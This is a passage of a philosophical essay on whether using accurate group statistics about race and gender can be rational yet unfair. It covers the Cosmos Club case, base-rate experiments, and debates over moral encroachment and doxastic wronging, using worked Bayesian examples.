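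As Gendler describes them, the experiments show particular distortions, but they don't measure whether people who apply an accurate stereotype end up further from the truth overall. Her claim that they often do rests on her judgment that the distortions often outweigh the gains in accuracy.

The losses were probably larger at the Cosmos Club. On Puddifoot's account, associating black men with the staff could have kept the woman from noticing Franklin's suit, or led her to mistake an ordinary walk through the lobby for work, though nobody knows what she noticed.

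### When the group no longer matters

Some evidence about an individual is so good that people should ignore the base rate. Cao and Banaji tested whether they do in *The base rate principle and the fairness principle in social judgment*. In 2016 they told 574 volunteers about Jonathan and Elizabeth, one of whom was a doctor and the other a nurse. Most participants said the two were equally likely to be the doctor. But on an Implicit Association Test, most were faster when Jonathan shared a category with "doctor."

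Some participants then learned that Elizabeth was the doctor. When asked again, they answered correctly, averaging 2.64 on a scale where 3 meant that Elizabeth was definitely the doctor. Their scores on the second association test still leaned toward Jonathan, at −0.20, where zero is neutral. Participants who had learned only where the two went on vacation scored −0.30, so learning Elizabeth's job had made little difference. Experiments with 808 and 659 people gave similar results, the second using the invented names Lapper and Affina. But when 1,417 people read about two men, a scientist and an artist, their association scores followed the facts.

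These results show how persistent an association can be, but they don't show anyone making a false judgment. The participants knew that Elizabeth was the doctor and said so. An association that affects reaction times reduces accuracy only if it also affects what people conclude.

In later experiments with 5,138 participants in total, the two researchers and a colleague found mistakes in people's stated judgments. In one scenario, a charity decides which medical professionals to invite to an event based only on whether they are doctors or nurses. It is likely to invite a doctor and unlikely to invite a nurse. Men are more likely than women to be doctors.

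Suppose the charity invites 90 percent of doctors and 10 percent of nurses. Suppose also that 80 percent of the men and 30 percent of the women are doctors. A man whose job is unknown has a 74 percent chance of an invitation, and a woman whose job is unknown has a 34 percent chance. Once someone knows that the woman is a doctor, her chance is 90 percent, the same as a male doctor's. Gender was useful only as a clue to the person's job. Using it after the job is known is inaccurate and unfair, so Gendler's conflict doesn't arise.

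In the first experiment, 399 participants rated the chance of an invitation from 1 to 7. They gave a male doctor 6.18 and a female doctor 4.36, but a female nurse 5.58 and a male nurse 3.70. The researchers call this *base rate intrusion*, the use of a group difference that other information has made irrelevant. They found it again with race, nationality and age.

The nurses' ratings, however, don't fit the idea that participants simply let the base rate influence their answers. The charity invites more men, so they should have rated the male nurse above the female nurse. They did the opposite, and even gave a female nurse a better chance than a female doctor. Many of them seem to have been rating how well the person fitted the job. The researchers considered the related possibility that people had reversed the question, and changed the scenario in a further experiment with 411 people. They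 left out the statements about men's and women's usual jobs and about who would get more invitations, and described the people as distinct individuals. The difference between the male doctor (5.76) and the female doctor (5.51) nearly vanished. Making only one or two of these changes did not fully work.

So people can set an irrelevant group difference aside, but they may need help. An employer who mentions the difference just before asking for a judgment probably makes this harder.

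### True figures put to the wrong use

An accurate statistic can also mislead someone who remembers it perfectly, if they are wrong about the circumstances in which it would continue to hold. Munton (2019), in *Beyond accuracy*, distinguishes a statistic's accuracy from its *projectability*, which is whether it can be extended to unobserved cases. She thinks that anyone who believes a statistic also assumes something, usually without noticing, about the circumstances in which it would hold, which she calls its "modal profile."

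For example, if the pilot moved to a base near the Cambodian border and kept using the 85 percent figure for Vietnamese jets, he would make bad estimates from a true statistic. As Munton says, this mistake isn't specific to race, although it can help explain what troubles people about racial generalizations.

In the imagined Cosmos Club, 40 black men are attendants and two are members, so 95 percent of the black men there are attendants. If Franklin had brought ten black guests to dinner, that share would have fallen to 77 percent, and it would fall further if the club admitted more black members. A woman who took the figure as a fact about black men would miss that it depends on whom one club had hired and admitted.

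People also make mistakes about which group a figure describes. *Base Rate Neglect as a Source of Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination* reports four experiments, with 9,002 participants in total, in which accurate information about top performers led people to false beliefs about groups of unequal size. For example, if 80 men and 20 women take a test, and eight men and two women get top marks, men make up 80 percent of the top performers even though one in ten of each group got top marks. Someone who concludes from the 80 percent that men are better at the test has neglected a base rate, the number of men who took it.

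This matters for Timothy, who knows that most senior scientists are men and so favors male applicants for a junior job. He needs to compare the share of male applicants who will become senior scientists with the share of female applicants who will, and those shares could be equal even though most senior scientists are men. Puddifoot is a little careless about this distinction herself. As an example of a useful stereotype, she says that a randomly chosen British woman is more likely to be a non-scientist than a scientist, citing a figure that women were 13 percent of people working in the sciences in 2014. Her conclusion is true, but it is also true of men, and the 13 percent figure doesn't establish it for either group.

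*Why Are Some Statistical Generalizations Epistemically Risky?*, a thesis from Virginia Tech, goes further and holds that statistics about marginalized groups are likely to be unreliable evidence. Some are unreliable, as Gendler concedes about arrest figures. But nearly all of the Cosmos Club's attendants were black, so this reply can't be complete.

In *Lost in (Modal) Space*, Munton (2023) defends ignoring some base rates even when they are sound. The argument assumes that people learn what is possible from their experience of what is actual. If so, matching every belief to existing proportions could help someone know how the world is but make it harder for her to know how it could be. For example, a girl whose idea of a physicist always follows the present numbers might be slow to realize that half of all physicists could be women. Ignoring those numbers could help her realize this, which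 is a real benefit, but it wouldn't make her any better at estimating how many physicists are women now.

Georgi Gardiner, a philosopher who has also written about Franklin's case, finds the error in a different step. She argues that the woman's evidence might have supported believing that Franklin was *probably* an attendant, but not believing outright that he was one, because the proportion of attendants in the building does nothing to rule out his being a member. Similarly, the owner of a lottery ticket can be almost certain that it will lose, but before the draw she isn't justified in believing outright that it will.

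On this view, the woman should have kept a credence and acted on it, for example by asking Franklin whether he worked there. A writer for Philosophie.ch (2022) suggests that a person in his position could complain "you don't know me!" That complaint fits Gardiner's diagnosis well, because the woman knew something about the people in the building but had noticed nothing about him in particular.

Gardiner's point removes the reason to form a belief like the woman's, but the difference in credence remains. A woman who politely asked every black man in the lobby whether he worked there, and never asked a white man, might be hedging exactly as she should, but she would still be treating black and white men differently because of a group statistic.

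### Condemning someone else's arithmetic

Most people dislike such differences in credence, at least when somebody else states them. Cao, Kleiman-Weiner and Banaji (2018), in *People Make the Same Bayesian Judgment They Criticize in Others*, told 199 people that a man and a woman had each performed surgery, and asked which was more likely to be a doctor. Ninety-three percent said that the two were equally likely. Participants then read about someone who said that the man was more likely to be a doctor. On scales from 1 to 7, they rated this answer 2.11 for fairness and 2.31 for accuracy on average.

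Person X can be right, because nurses carry out some minor surgery. Take a version in which one of the two people is a doctor and the other is a nurse. Suppose there is a 70 percent chance that the man is the doctor, and that doctors are three times as likely as nurses to perform surgery. Bayes' theorem then gives:

- If the man performed surgery, the chance that he is the doctor is (0.70 × 3) / (0.70 × 3 + 0.30), or about 88 percent.
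- If the woman performed surgery, the chance that she is the doctor is (0.30 × 3) / (0.30 × 3 + 0.70), or about 56 percent.

If only doctors performed surgery, both answers would be 100 percent and gender would make no difference, as in the charity example. The base rate matters here because the evidence about the individual is imperfect.

In another study, 896 people estimated the probabilities in this scenario. Those who learned that the man had performed surgery put the chance that he was the doctor at 86.4 percent on average, and those who learned that the woman had performed it put hers at 78.0 percent. The researchers applied Bayes' theorem to what participants said about doctors, nurses and surgery, and calculated that the answers should have been 87.7 and 72.2 percent. The participants' estimates were therefore roughly what the theorem required, though a little high for the woman.

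Cao and colleagues tested whether the same individuals did both things. They first asked 348 people how likely it was that a man or a woman who had communicated with air traffic control during a flight was the pilot. The average answer was 89.7 percent for the man and 67.8 percent for the woman. Participants later rated person X's remark about the surgeons, giving it an average of 3.29 out of 7. Even those who gave person X the lowest possible marks had thought the man more likely to be the pilot.

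The disapproval also cost person X money. In a study of 402 people, each participant received 30 cents and could give some of it to person X. They gave an average of 4 cents to a person X who said the man was more likely to have the job and 10 cents to one who called the chances equal. But the disapproval depended on the profession. When 604 people judged butchers, firefighters or construction workers, at least a third in each group agreed that the man was more likely to have the job, and their ratings of person X were close to neutral.

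The researchers offer a more charitable explanation than hypocrisy. Participants may have thought that someone who volunteers such a remark is more likely to be a sexist than a statistician. In that case they were judging person X by a base rate. They may also have read "equally likely" as a statement about how to treat people, much as Tetlock's participants may have done with insurance premiums. Either way, their disapproval isn't evidence that person X was inaccurate.

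### The price of ignoring a sound statistic

A defender of Gendler can accept nearly all of this. If a figure is correct, comes from the right population, and affects a judgment only once, ignoring it will still make a person's estimates worse on average. The hypertension figures give an idea of how much worse.

A doctor who sees equal numbers of black and white patients could start from the hypertension rate for each group, 41 percent for black patients and 27 percent for white patients, or from the overall rate of 34 percent. The Brier score measures her accuracy. It is the average, over many patients, of the squared difference between her credence that a patient has hypertension and the truth, which is 1 if the patient has it and 0 if not. Lower scores are better.

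If she knows nothing else about her patients, using each group's own rate gives an expected error of half of (0.41 × 0.59) plus half of (0.27 × 0.73), which is 0.2195. Using 34 percent for everyone misses each group's rate by 7 percentage points, which adds 0.07², or 0.0049, to the expected error. The table also shows her expected error when she has a weak clue or a good test, with accuracies invented for the example.

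| What she knows about each patient | Expected error with separate rates | Expected error with one rate for all |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.2195 | 0.2244 |
| A clue that is right 60 percent of the time | 0.2117 | 0.2163 |
| A test that is right 90 percent of the time | 0.0855 | 0.0864 |

Ignoring race increases her error in every row, so Gendler's defender is right. But the increase is small, and with a good test it is tiny. Getting the test result reduces her error far more than knowing the group rates does. If the groups differed more, such as 85 percent versus 15 percent, ignoring the base rate would increase her error much more.

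The table also shows how much Puddifoot's worry matters. Suppose that thinking about a patient's race makes the doctor slightly careless, so that her test is right 89 percent of the time instead of 90. Her error with separate rates rises to 0.0926, which is worse than if she had ignored race and paid full attention to the test. With the weak clue, accuracy would have to fall from 60 percent to about 56 before the loss cancelled the gain from using separate rates. Puddifoot's worry is therefore most convincing when there is good evidence about the individual that a stereotype could lead someone to misjudge.

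She grants that a stereotype can help when there is little evidence about the individual, but says that these cases are "few and far between." That seems too optimistic, because doctors have to choose which possibilities to check before they have test results, and people constantly make quick guesses about strangers. But many people who lack evidence about the individual could easily get some.

A panel can also read anonymous applications before considering any relevant group figures. More time helps too. In a 1991 experiment by Richard Martell, participants rated men's police work above women's when they were hurried and distracted, but the difference was smaller when they could give the task their full attention.

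Puddifoot's later chapter still describes a dilemma, but a different one from Gendler's. Stereotyping can distort a person's evidence, while avoiding it can lead them to neglect base rates and spend effort suppressing associations. Both options threaten accuracy. A person who can use a statistic deliberately and only once avoids much of the distortion without neglecting base rates or having to suppress associations.

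The rational-or-fair version therefore holds only where the group statistic is sound, the evidence about the individual is weak and hard to improve, and the person judging can use the statistic without distorting the rest of the evidence. In those cases the most accurate credence differs from one group to another. Few people would object to a doctor who checks her black patients for hypertension a little sooner, but most participants in the surgery study objected to the same kind of reasoning about a woman who had performed an operation.

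## Whether morality changes what it is rational to believe

Gendler thinks that when a group statistic makes a judgment more accurate, the person who uses it is both rational and unfair. Some philosophers reply that the unfairness of a belief can help make it irrational. They defend *moral encroachment*, the view that moral considerations affect whether a belief or credence is epistemically justified, even when those considerations don't bear on whether it is true.

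Many of them also believe in *doxastic wronging*, which means wronging a person by what one believes about them, apart from any action. Basu (2021), in *A Tale of Two Doctrines*, accepts both ideas but keeps them separate. In 1953 Richard Rudner argued that scientists need stronger evidence to call a drug safe than to approve a machine for stamping belt buckles, because a mistake about the drug could kill people. That is moral encroachment, but nobody in the example wrongs anyone just by believing something. Sarah Stroud and Simon Keller hold roughly the reverse view, that friends owe each other some partiality in what they believe, but not that friendship changes what the evidence justifies.

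Only moral encroachment, the view that morality can affect whether a belief is justified, offers a way out of Gendler's dilemma. If beliefs can wrong people but morality has no effect on justification, her problem is worse than she thought, because a person could wrong a stranger just by believing what the evidence supports, without saying or doing anything.

### Raising the threshold

In *Radical Moral Encroachment*, Rima Basu puts numbers on a variant of the Cosmos Club story. Agnes wants her coat at a club where male guests and male staff all wear tuxedos. There are about 500 guests, five of them black, and 50 staff, all of them black. Agnes sees a black man standing to one side and tells her friend that he is a staff member. Of the 55 black people in the building, 50 work there, so she has a 91 percent chance of being right.

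People form beliefs on weaker evidence than that. Someone who hears there is a 90 percent chance of rain can reasonably believe it will rain. If the same threshold applied to every belief, and 90 percent met it, Agnes's belief would be justified too.

Basu thinks the threshold moves. If a waiter is "pretty sure" that none of the dishes contains nuts, a diner who merely dislikes nuts can believe him, but a diner whose companion has a deadly allergy should not. In the same way, a history of racial exclusion raises the threshold for believing that a black man at the club is staff. If the threshold rises to 95 percent, Agnes's 91 percent confidence falls short. Her evidence hasn't changed, so she can stay that confident that the man works there, but she can't treat the question as settled.

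However, any threshold short of certainty gives an odd result. If the club had let in one black guest that night instead of five, the chance that the man was staff would have been 98 percent. Agnes would then have passed the 95 percent threshold because the club had excluded more black people. Basu seems to see this difficulty, since she says in a footnote that the moral resistance to such a belief remains however high the probability is. If it does remain, a higher threshold can't be the whole explanation.

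It also isn't obvious where the threshold should be. Elementary decision theory gives one answer for cases in which someone must either rely on a belief or not:

threshold = cost of being wrong / (cost of being wrong + gain from being right)

The threshold is 80 percent if being wrong is four times as bad as being right is good, and about 95 percent if it is twenty times as bad. At odds of 50 to 5, Agnes should rely on her belief only if a mistake would be less than ten times as bad as getting her coat promptly would be good.

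Bolinger (2018), in *The rational impermissibility of accepting (some) racial generalizations*, gives a more careful account along these lines. Her subject is *acceptance*, which means taking something for granted in deciding what to do and no longer looking for evidence about it. Whether a person may accept something depends on whether being certain of it would change what she should do. If it wouldn't, her remaining doubt makes no difference and she can ignore it. If the woman at the Cosmos Club had been certain that Franklin was an attendant, it would have been best to hand him her ticket. Given her actual evidence, it was better to wait for someone in uniform, so she wasn't entitled to take it for granted that he worked there.

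This depends on the mistake being fairly serious, and a single mistake may not be. Bolinger replies that the woman was one of many people who make this mistake. Strangers repeatedly take successful black Americans for waiters or valets, and together these mistakes give them fewer chances to show authority and advance. Bolinger compares this with Derek Parfit's example of a thousand torturers who each press a button that makes nobody's pain noticeably worse, although together they cause agony. An unusual inference about Franklin would not have added to such a pattern.

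Two of her variations support the idea that the consequences of a mistake matter. In one, a guest takes Franklin for an attendant and walks over to order a drink, knowing that every attendant wears a nameplate, so he will notice any mistake before he speaks. Bolinger thinks the guest has done nothing wrong. In the other, Franklin dresses as a staff member for a Halloween party at a club whose staff are all white, and a woman hands him her coat check. He can hardly complain, since he chose the costume. The false belief is the same in both cases as it was at the Cosmos Club, so its content alone can't be what was wrong there.

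Fritz's *Moral Encroachment and Reasons of the Wrong Kind* has an example without stereotypes. Ava and César both vaguely remember parking their cars legally. If Ava is mistaken, she may get a written warning. César has just heard that a deranged traffic officer will kill five people if he finds César's car parked illegally. Their evidence is equally good, but César can't just believe that his car is fine and stay in his easy chair.

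A critic could say that the danger affects what César should do, but not what it is rational for him to believe. If a demon offered a million dollars to charity on condition that you stop believing that 2 + 2 = 4, it would be good to stop, but you would have no more reason to doubt the sum. Fritz thinks the two cases differ because the traffic officer makes César ask whether he might be misremembering, whereas the demon only makes you wish you could drop the belief. He argues that the moral badness of what a person might do if a belief were false can affect whether the belief is rational. He calls this *moderate* moral encroachment. On the *radical* kind, the moral badness of the belief itself affects whether it is rational.

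Even the moderate kind is controversial. In 1956 Richard Jeffrey answered Rudner by saying that scientists should just assign probabilities to hypotheses and let others decide what to do about them. If César followed that advice, he would keep his credence and go to check the car, and what he believes outright would hardly matter. Bolinger's best reply is that nobody can keep every possibility in mind. Someone deciding whether to stop for groceries has to assume that the store hasn't burned down. People therefore need some way to choose what to take for granted, and the harm a mistake could do seems an obvious thing to consider. But this encroachment is modest, because it leaves the 91 percent unchanged.

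### Possibilities that a person must rule out

Evidence can be inadequate even when it makes a claim highly probable. Suppose a bus injures a man, and one company, whose buses are all blue, owns 90 percent of the buses in town. Most people think a court shouldn't find the company liable on that evidence alone. But if two companies had equally many buses, and a witness who is right 80 percent of the time said the bus was blue, the court could rely on him. The court would then be acting on a lower probability, so something other than probability must make the difference.

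One explanation is that the company's share of the buses doesn't let the court dismiss the possibility that this particular bus was green. Sarah Moss uses an idea of this kind to explain moral encroachment. On her account, anyone who judges a person by group statistics morally ought to keep in mind that the person may be an exception. This demand makes the possibility relevant, and a person has to rule out relevant possibilities before she believes otherwise. Agnes would have to rule out that the man is a guest. The 91 percent figure can't rule this out, because the group it describes includes five black guests, and he might be one of them. The 98 percent figure can't rule it out either, so Moss avoids the odd result that a more exclusive club makes the belief easier to justify.

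Gardiner agrees that the woman at the Cosmos Club ignored a relevant possibility, that the man was a member, but thinks ordinary epistemic considerations made it relevant, such as that it was true or that people often make this mistake. Basu objects that the mistake wasn't common, because the club had hardly any black members and people who took a black man there for an attendant were seldom wrong. Basu adds that even if the man had been an attendant, and the possibility therefore false, it would still have been racist not to consider that he might be a member. This is a fair challenge, but it won't persuade anyone who thinks that in that case the woman would have been justified and merely rude.

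Moss applies her view to credences as well as outright beliefs. That makes it more ambitious than Bolinger's and more exposed to the mathematical objection below.

### Beliefs as wrongs

In the television comedy *Grace and Frankie*, Grace's daughters learn that she thinks one has ruined the family company and the other has wasted her degree. Grace apologizes for saying it, but her daughter Mallory answers that what hurts is that Grace believed it.

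Basu thinks Mallory is right, and says that doxastic wrongs have three marks. They are wrongs *to* somebody, they lie in the belief and not in its consequences, and they depend on what the belief is about. People need others to think of them in certain ways if they are to keep their self-respect. In another of her examples, from the philosopher Hilde Lindemann, a doctor calls an unresponsive patient "a plant" and tells a medical student to keep her watered. The patient will probably never know, but on this view the doctor wrongs her by thinking of her that way.

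Basu extends this to people who mean no harm. In her example, Nathaniel, a visitor from the North, counts the staff at southern clubs out of curiosity. He counts Franklin among them, says nothing and goes home. Basu thinks Nathaniel wrongs Franklin, and that he would have done wrong even if the man he counted had been an attendant.

Mark Schroeder thinks a belief wrongs someone only if it is false and makes their contribution out to be less than it is. His view has a simple link to moral encroachment, because the wrong is part of what makes the error bad, and the worse an error would be, the better the evidence a belief needs. Basu has no such simple link, because if true beliefs can wrong people too, becoming more certain that a belief is true does nothing to remove the wrong.

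Fritz thinks that both go too far. He compares belief with other states of mind that can be morally bad. A cruel joke can be funny even if it may be wrong to laugh at it, and a friend's house can be enviable even if it may be wrong to envy it. Similarly, if it would be morally wrong to believe something, that is no reason to think the evidence for it is weak or insufficient. He concludes that the badness of a belief is more like the demon's bribe than like César's traffic officer.

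This comparison doesn't work against Schroeder, who thinks that only false beliefs wrong people, so Fritz gives a different argument against him. As a young man, Duane can't remember whether he promised his dying grandmother to put flowers on her grave on a certain day, and he stays home to play video games without trying to find out. Years later, as a better man, he learns that he never made the promise, and he is relieved. Aidan, a waiter, sees that a family is black and assumes for that reason that they will leave a poor tip. Fritz thinks that if Aidan reformed and then learned that they did leave a poor tip, he would not be relieved. But if only false beliefs wronged people, Aidan would have learned, like Duane, that he had avoided wronging anyone by luck. The argument has some force, although a reformed Aidan might be slightly glad that he hadn't also been wrong about the family.

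A more basic doubt is whether the belief itself ever wrongs anyone. Goodsell and Hawthorne (2024), in *Morality Does Not Encroach*, test this with a case that keeps the woman's inference but changes the circumstances. At their fictional Universe Club, discrimination has left nearly all the people of one ethnic group working as staff. Sally, a union organizer from that group, sees Jim, who also belongs to it, and assumes that he is staff. She introduces herself, hoping to recruit him to a union. In fact he is a member of the club and an eminent scholar. Sally has used the same kind of statistic as the woman at the Cosmos Club and made the same mistake, but it is far from clear that she has wronged Jim. If she hasn't, what wronged Franklin was mainly the order to fetch a coat, or the contempt behind it.

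Basu could answer that Sally does wrong Jim a little, as Nathaniel wrongs Franklin. But Nathaniel may seem to be in the wrong because he was counting people as though they were furniture, whereas Sally was trying to help.

David Enoch and Levi Spectre deny that a belief can wrong anyone in *There Is No Such Thing as Doxastic Wrongdoing*. They accept that people take offense at beliefs, expect apologies for them and sometimes apologize for their own, but they don't think it follows that beliefs can wrong people. Offensive beliefs usually come with other things to object to, which makes this position easier to accept. Basu imagines a man who believes that women are bad drivers but promises never to treat a woman differently because of it. She says his belief is still insulting. It is, but he probably reached it carelessly, and women may be objecting to that.

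A cleaner test needs a believer who has done nothing else wrong. Goodsell and Hawthorne describe someone who sees a thief steal a book and mistakenly believes the thief is Ned, because the two happen to look exactly alike. They think this seems to wrong Ned, who would certainly want the person to learn the truth. But it is hard to say what the person ought to have done differently, so it is doubtful that the belief wrongs Ned rather than just being bad luck for him.

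If Enoch and Spectre are right, the radical kind of moral encroachment loses its main support. Bolinger's account does not, because she deliberately avoids relying on doxastic wronging. She assumes only that acting on a mistaken belief can harm or wrong someone.

### Mary's new job

The remaining form of moral encroachment concerns credences from the start. In *Moral Obligation and Epistemic Risk*, Babic and Johnson King (2019) ask you to imagine reading a newspaper report about a survey of 500 men and 500 women who work in higher education. Among the women, 30 percent are faculty and 70 percent are administrative assistants. Among the men, the proportions are reversed. You knew nothing about these proportions before. Later that day, a new neighbor, Mary, tells you she is about to start work at the local university but doesn't say what her job will be. They ask how likely it is that she will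 be on the faculty.

Most people who trust the survey would say 30 percent. Babic and Johnson King deny that reason requires this, because a posterior depends on the prior as well as the evidence. They describe the prior as a number of *pseudo-observations*, which are imaginary earlier meetings with women who work at universities. Suppose that your prior is worth *a* meetings with faculty and *b* with assistants. The survey adds 150 faculty and 350 assistants, so that

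P(Mary is faculty) = (a + 150) / (a + b + 500)

Their example of a morally good thinker starts with 300 faculty and 100 assistants, all imaginary. After she reads the survey, her count is 450 faculty out of 900 people, so she thinks Mary is equally likely to be faculty or an assistant.

Moral considerations enter through the choice of prior. Someone may think it worse to underestimate Mary than to overestimate her, just as a weather forecaster worries more about missing a tornado than about raising a false alarm. Babic and Johnson King show how such a person could start with a credence of 70 percent that Mary is faculty, where the person's expected penalty for inaccuracy is the same whether or not Mary is. She then updates by Bayes' theorem like anyone else. They conclude that reason and morality don't conflict in such cases. Her reluctance to think the worst of Mary is rationally permissible,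 though not required.

Setting the formula equal to one half gives 2a + 300 = a + b + 500, so *a* must exceed *b* by exactly 200. Your prior has to be the same as if you had already met 200 more women faculty than women assistants. The table shows the results for several priors.

| Imaginary faculty | Imaginary assistants | Credence before the survey | Credence after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 30.1% |
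| 7 | 3 | 70% | 30.8% |
| 350 | 150 | 70% | 50% |
| 300 | 100 | 75% | 50% |

The two priors that start at 70 percent are the important ones. A person with the attitude to error that Babic and Johnson King describe should start at 70 percent, but that attitude doesn't settle whether she should give this starting point the weight of ten women or of 500. With ten, she ends up where the survey alone would have led her. With 500, she reaches one half, but only because her imaginary women are as numerous as the real ones and split in the reverse proportions. The weight of the prior is therefore Mary's main protection, and thinking it worse to underestimate her is not by itself a reason to choose a heavy prior.

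They have a good reply to anyone who says that a person without information should start out neutral. The evenly spread prior in the table's top row is also equivalent to imaginary evidence, one woman of each kind, and using it means treating the two errors as equally bad, which is a moral position. They say that someone who insists on treating the errors as equally bad here may be rational but is a jerk. Still, a survey of 500 quickly outweighs a prior equivalent to observing two women, but not one equivalent to observing 400.

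The resulting equality is also incomplete. Suppose a man called Mark, who is also about to start work at the university, moves in on the other side. If the thinker with 300 and 100 uses the same prior for men, her credence that he is faculty will be 650 out of 900, or 72 percent. She no longer thinks Mary is probably an assistant, but she still judges the two neighbors differently because of their sex. To give them equal credences of one half, she would need a prior for men that favored assistants as strongly as her prior for women favors faculty.

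More evidence brings the conflict back. If the survey had covered 5,000 women and found the same proportions, the same thinker would put Mary's chance at 33 percent. Babic and Johnson King accept that enough data will change anyone's estimate, and say that good people's estimates merely change more slowly. They leave open how lopsided a permissible prior may be. They also accept that credence must match the group's figure when that figure is known and nothing distinguishes the group's members, but they think such cases almost never arise in real life, because you usually know something else about the person. But that knowledge may lower the probability that she is faculty as easily as raise it.

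Caring more about one kind of error also doesn't change which credence is best once the true proportion is known. Babic and Johnson King allow only *strictly proper* ways of scoring accuracy, on which a person always expects her own credence to do better than any other. If 30 percent of such women are faculty, a credence of 30 percent gets the best average score on every such rule, even one that penalizes one kind of error more heavily. On the Brier score, a credence of 50 percent would add 0.04 to the average error, about eight times as much as ignoring race added in the hypertension example.

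So their claim that no conflict arises holds only when the evidence is modest, the prior is strong, and fairness requires only that we not conclude that Mary is probably an assistant. They do make one important point against Gendler, that a single survey doesn't force any particular credence on a rational person.

### Joan and the other 999 women

Goodsell and Hawthorne argue that no form of moral encroachment can work. They begin with *harmony*, the claim that a belief which wrongs someone is never epistemically justified. Taken literally, this is false. Suppose an evil psychologist has rigged a nuclear bomb to go off if you come to believe that he owns an even number of cars. You must avoid believing it, but you may have excellent evidence that it is true. So harmony has to be limited to beliefs that wrong people directly, such as racist beliefs.

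Their counterexample is a club that had only white members until today, when its racist owner had a change of heart that nobody could have predicted. Jacob is the first member who isn't white. Jerry, a visitor, sees him and reasons as follows:

1. Jacob is not white.
2. The club had only white members yesterday, and it still does unless the owner has suddenly changed his mind.
3. The owner has not suddenly changed his mind.
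4. So Jacob is staff.

Jerry knows that the first two statements are true and has strong reason to believe the third. None of these beliefs wrongs Jacob. If careful deduction from justified beliefs leads to justified beliefs, Jerry's conclusion is also justified. Yet if the woman at the Cosmos Club wronged Franklin by her belief about him, Jerry surely wrongs Jacob in the same way.

Schroeder's version of harmony has trouble even with beliefs about ancient history. Goodsell and Hawthorne imagine that King Cheng of Zhou had to fight for his throne but conspirators forged every surviving record to show a smooth succession. A historian who trusts the records will believe the king achieved less than he did. On Schroeder's view, this false belief wrongs the king, so it can't be justified, however good the forgeries are.

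A defender of encroachment could give up harmony and still hope for a smaller effect. Goodsell and Hawthorne reply that any effect worth having must affect credences, because much of what people object to is weaker than outright belief. A woman might grip her handbag as a stranger from some ethnic group approaches. She only suspects that he might rob her, since if she believed he would, she would do more than grip it. If morality makes her suspicion irrational, it must also affect her credence, because suspecting something involves having more than a negligible credence in it. Elizabeth Jackson and James Fritz had already argued in 2021 that the main arguments for radical encroachment on belief apply just as well to credence.

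In the proof's example, a visitor called Victor wants to impress a company's managers. He knows that 10 of the company's 1,000 women are managers. He hears a woman named Joan talking outside and relaxes because he thinks she is very unlikely to be a manager, but she is one. Suppose that nothing in his evidence singles Joan out, so by ordinary epistemic standards his credence that she is a manager should be about 1 percent. Suppose also that by moral standards it should be higher.

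1. Give each woman a 1 if she is a manager and a 0 if she isn't. Victor is certain that the 1,000 numbers add up to 10.
2. His credence that a particular woman is a manager equals the number he expects for her.
3. If his credences obey the laws of probability, the numbers he expects for the individual women add up to the total he expects. So his 1,000 credences add up to 10, and their average is 1 percent.
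4. If he raises his credence for Joan to 30 percent, his credences for the other 999 women must add up to 9.7. That is about 0.97 percent each, a little less than before.
5. If he raises his credence for every woman, even to 1.2 percent, they add up to 12, which breaks the laws of probability.

Victor therefore can't be more generous to women in general. He can be more generous to Joan only by being less generous to her colleagues, which is unfair to them and has nothing to do with the evidence. Even if he owes Joan special care because he is about to meet her, as a defender might say, he would owe the same care to each of the other women when he met them, and his credences would still have to add up to 10.

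Disobeying the laws of probability wouldn't solve his problem. Goodsell and Hawthorne offer him 1,000 bets, one on each woman. If he declines a bet, he gets 1 point. If he accepts, he gets slightly less than 100 points, say 99, if the woman is a manager and nothing if she isn't. Accepting every bet would earn him 990 points, and declining every bet would earn him 1,000. He knows this in advance, so it would be foolish not to decline at least one. But when he declines a bet on a woman, he treats her as having about a 1 percent chance of being a manager, whatever he says his credence is.

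The proof is simplest when Victor knows the total. In another version he doesn't, but he picks 300 of the women at random from a list and learns that none of them is a manager. The chance of this would be about one in a hundred million if 50 of the 1,000 women were managers, and almost 3 percent if only 10 were. To keep expecting many women managers, Victor must either suspect that something biased his choice of names or have been overwhelmingly confident at the start.

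Babic and Johnson King's prior is an example of such confidence. If Victor started with 300 imaginary women who were managers and 100 who weren't, and then found no managers in a sample of 300 real women, he would have 300 managers out of 700 women. He would still think it 43 percent likely that Joan was a manager. Babic and Johnson King don't recommend that prior for this company, but they don't say what would rule it out. It would also make Victor too kind to the company, since the sample should make him suspect that whoever promotes people there is sexist. Goodsell and Hawthorne call credences like these morally as well as epistemically bad, and they seem right about this.

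### What survives the proof

The proof does not refute Bolinger's account or Fritz's moderate encroachment. Neither requires Victor to think that Joan has a better than 1 percent chance of being a manager. They imply only that he shouldn't take it for granted that she isn't one if doing so might insult her. That position is coherent. In fact, if 99 percent were always enough for outright belief, Victor could believe of each of the 1,000 women that she was not a manager, while knowing that ten of them were.

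Goodsell and Hawthorne would answer that this leaves out the credences and suspicions that made people want moral encroachment in the first place. They also argue that an effect of high stakes on outright belief can't be the general mechanism, since it doesn't explain what is wrong with suspicions. But moral encroachment needn't work through a single mechanism or account for every offensive attitude, so this step of their argument is much weaker than the proof.

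Fritz accepts the consequence. In a second version of Aidan's story, the waiter's evidence makes it 80 percent likely that any given black diner will tip below 20 percent, and his credence that this family will do so is exactly 0.8. Fritz says the waiter's credence is rational and that a diner who learned of it could rightly complain. Gendler's conflict therefore remains, but it involves a credence instead of an outright belief.

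Basu has moved in the same direction. In earlier work she defended the view that morality and good reasoning never conflict, but in a 2021 footnote she says that she is now "walking back" that view, because meeting a standard is different from doing no wrong. Scientists who test a drug as strictly as morality demands have done everything they should as investigators, but the drug may still kill people. Similarly, someone who meets a raised threshold for a belief about another person may be justified in holding it and still wrong that person. She suggests, more tentatively, that even true and well-supported beliefs might wrong people, as when someone learns private details about a person from stolen or leaked information. On this account, moral encroachment makes conflicts between morality and good reasoning rarer but doesn't eliminate them.

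### Real, dissolved or misdescribed

Goodsell and Hawthorne think Gendler's dilemma is real but not very difficult. Sometimes the best-supported credence is one that a decent person would rather not have. If having it is morally wrong, as in the case of the bomb, the moral requirement takes priority. They think such cases are unusual, because people whose credences ignore the evidence tend to make bad decisions even with good intentions. The woman at the Cosmos Club could have kept her credence without ordering a man in a suit to fetch her coat.

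Schroeder, and Basu in her earlier work, dissolve the dilemma by arguing that a belief that wrongs someone was never justified. Babic and Johnson King dissolve it by arguing that rationality permits what morality requires. Moss would dissolve it for credences as well as beliefs, and the proof damages that claim most. Bolinger dissolves it only for what people take for granted, which includes what the woman assumed when she gave Franklin her coat check, but not a credence that someone keeps to herself.

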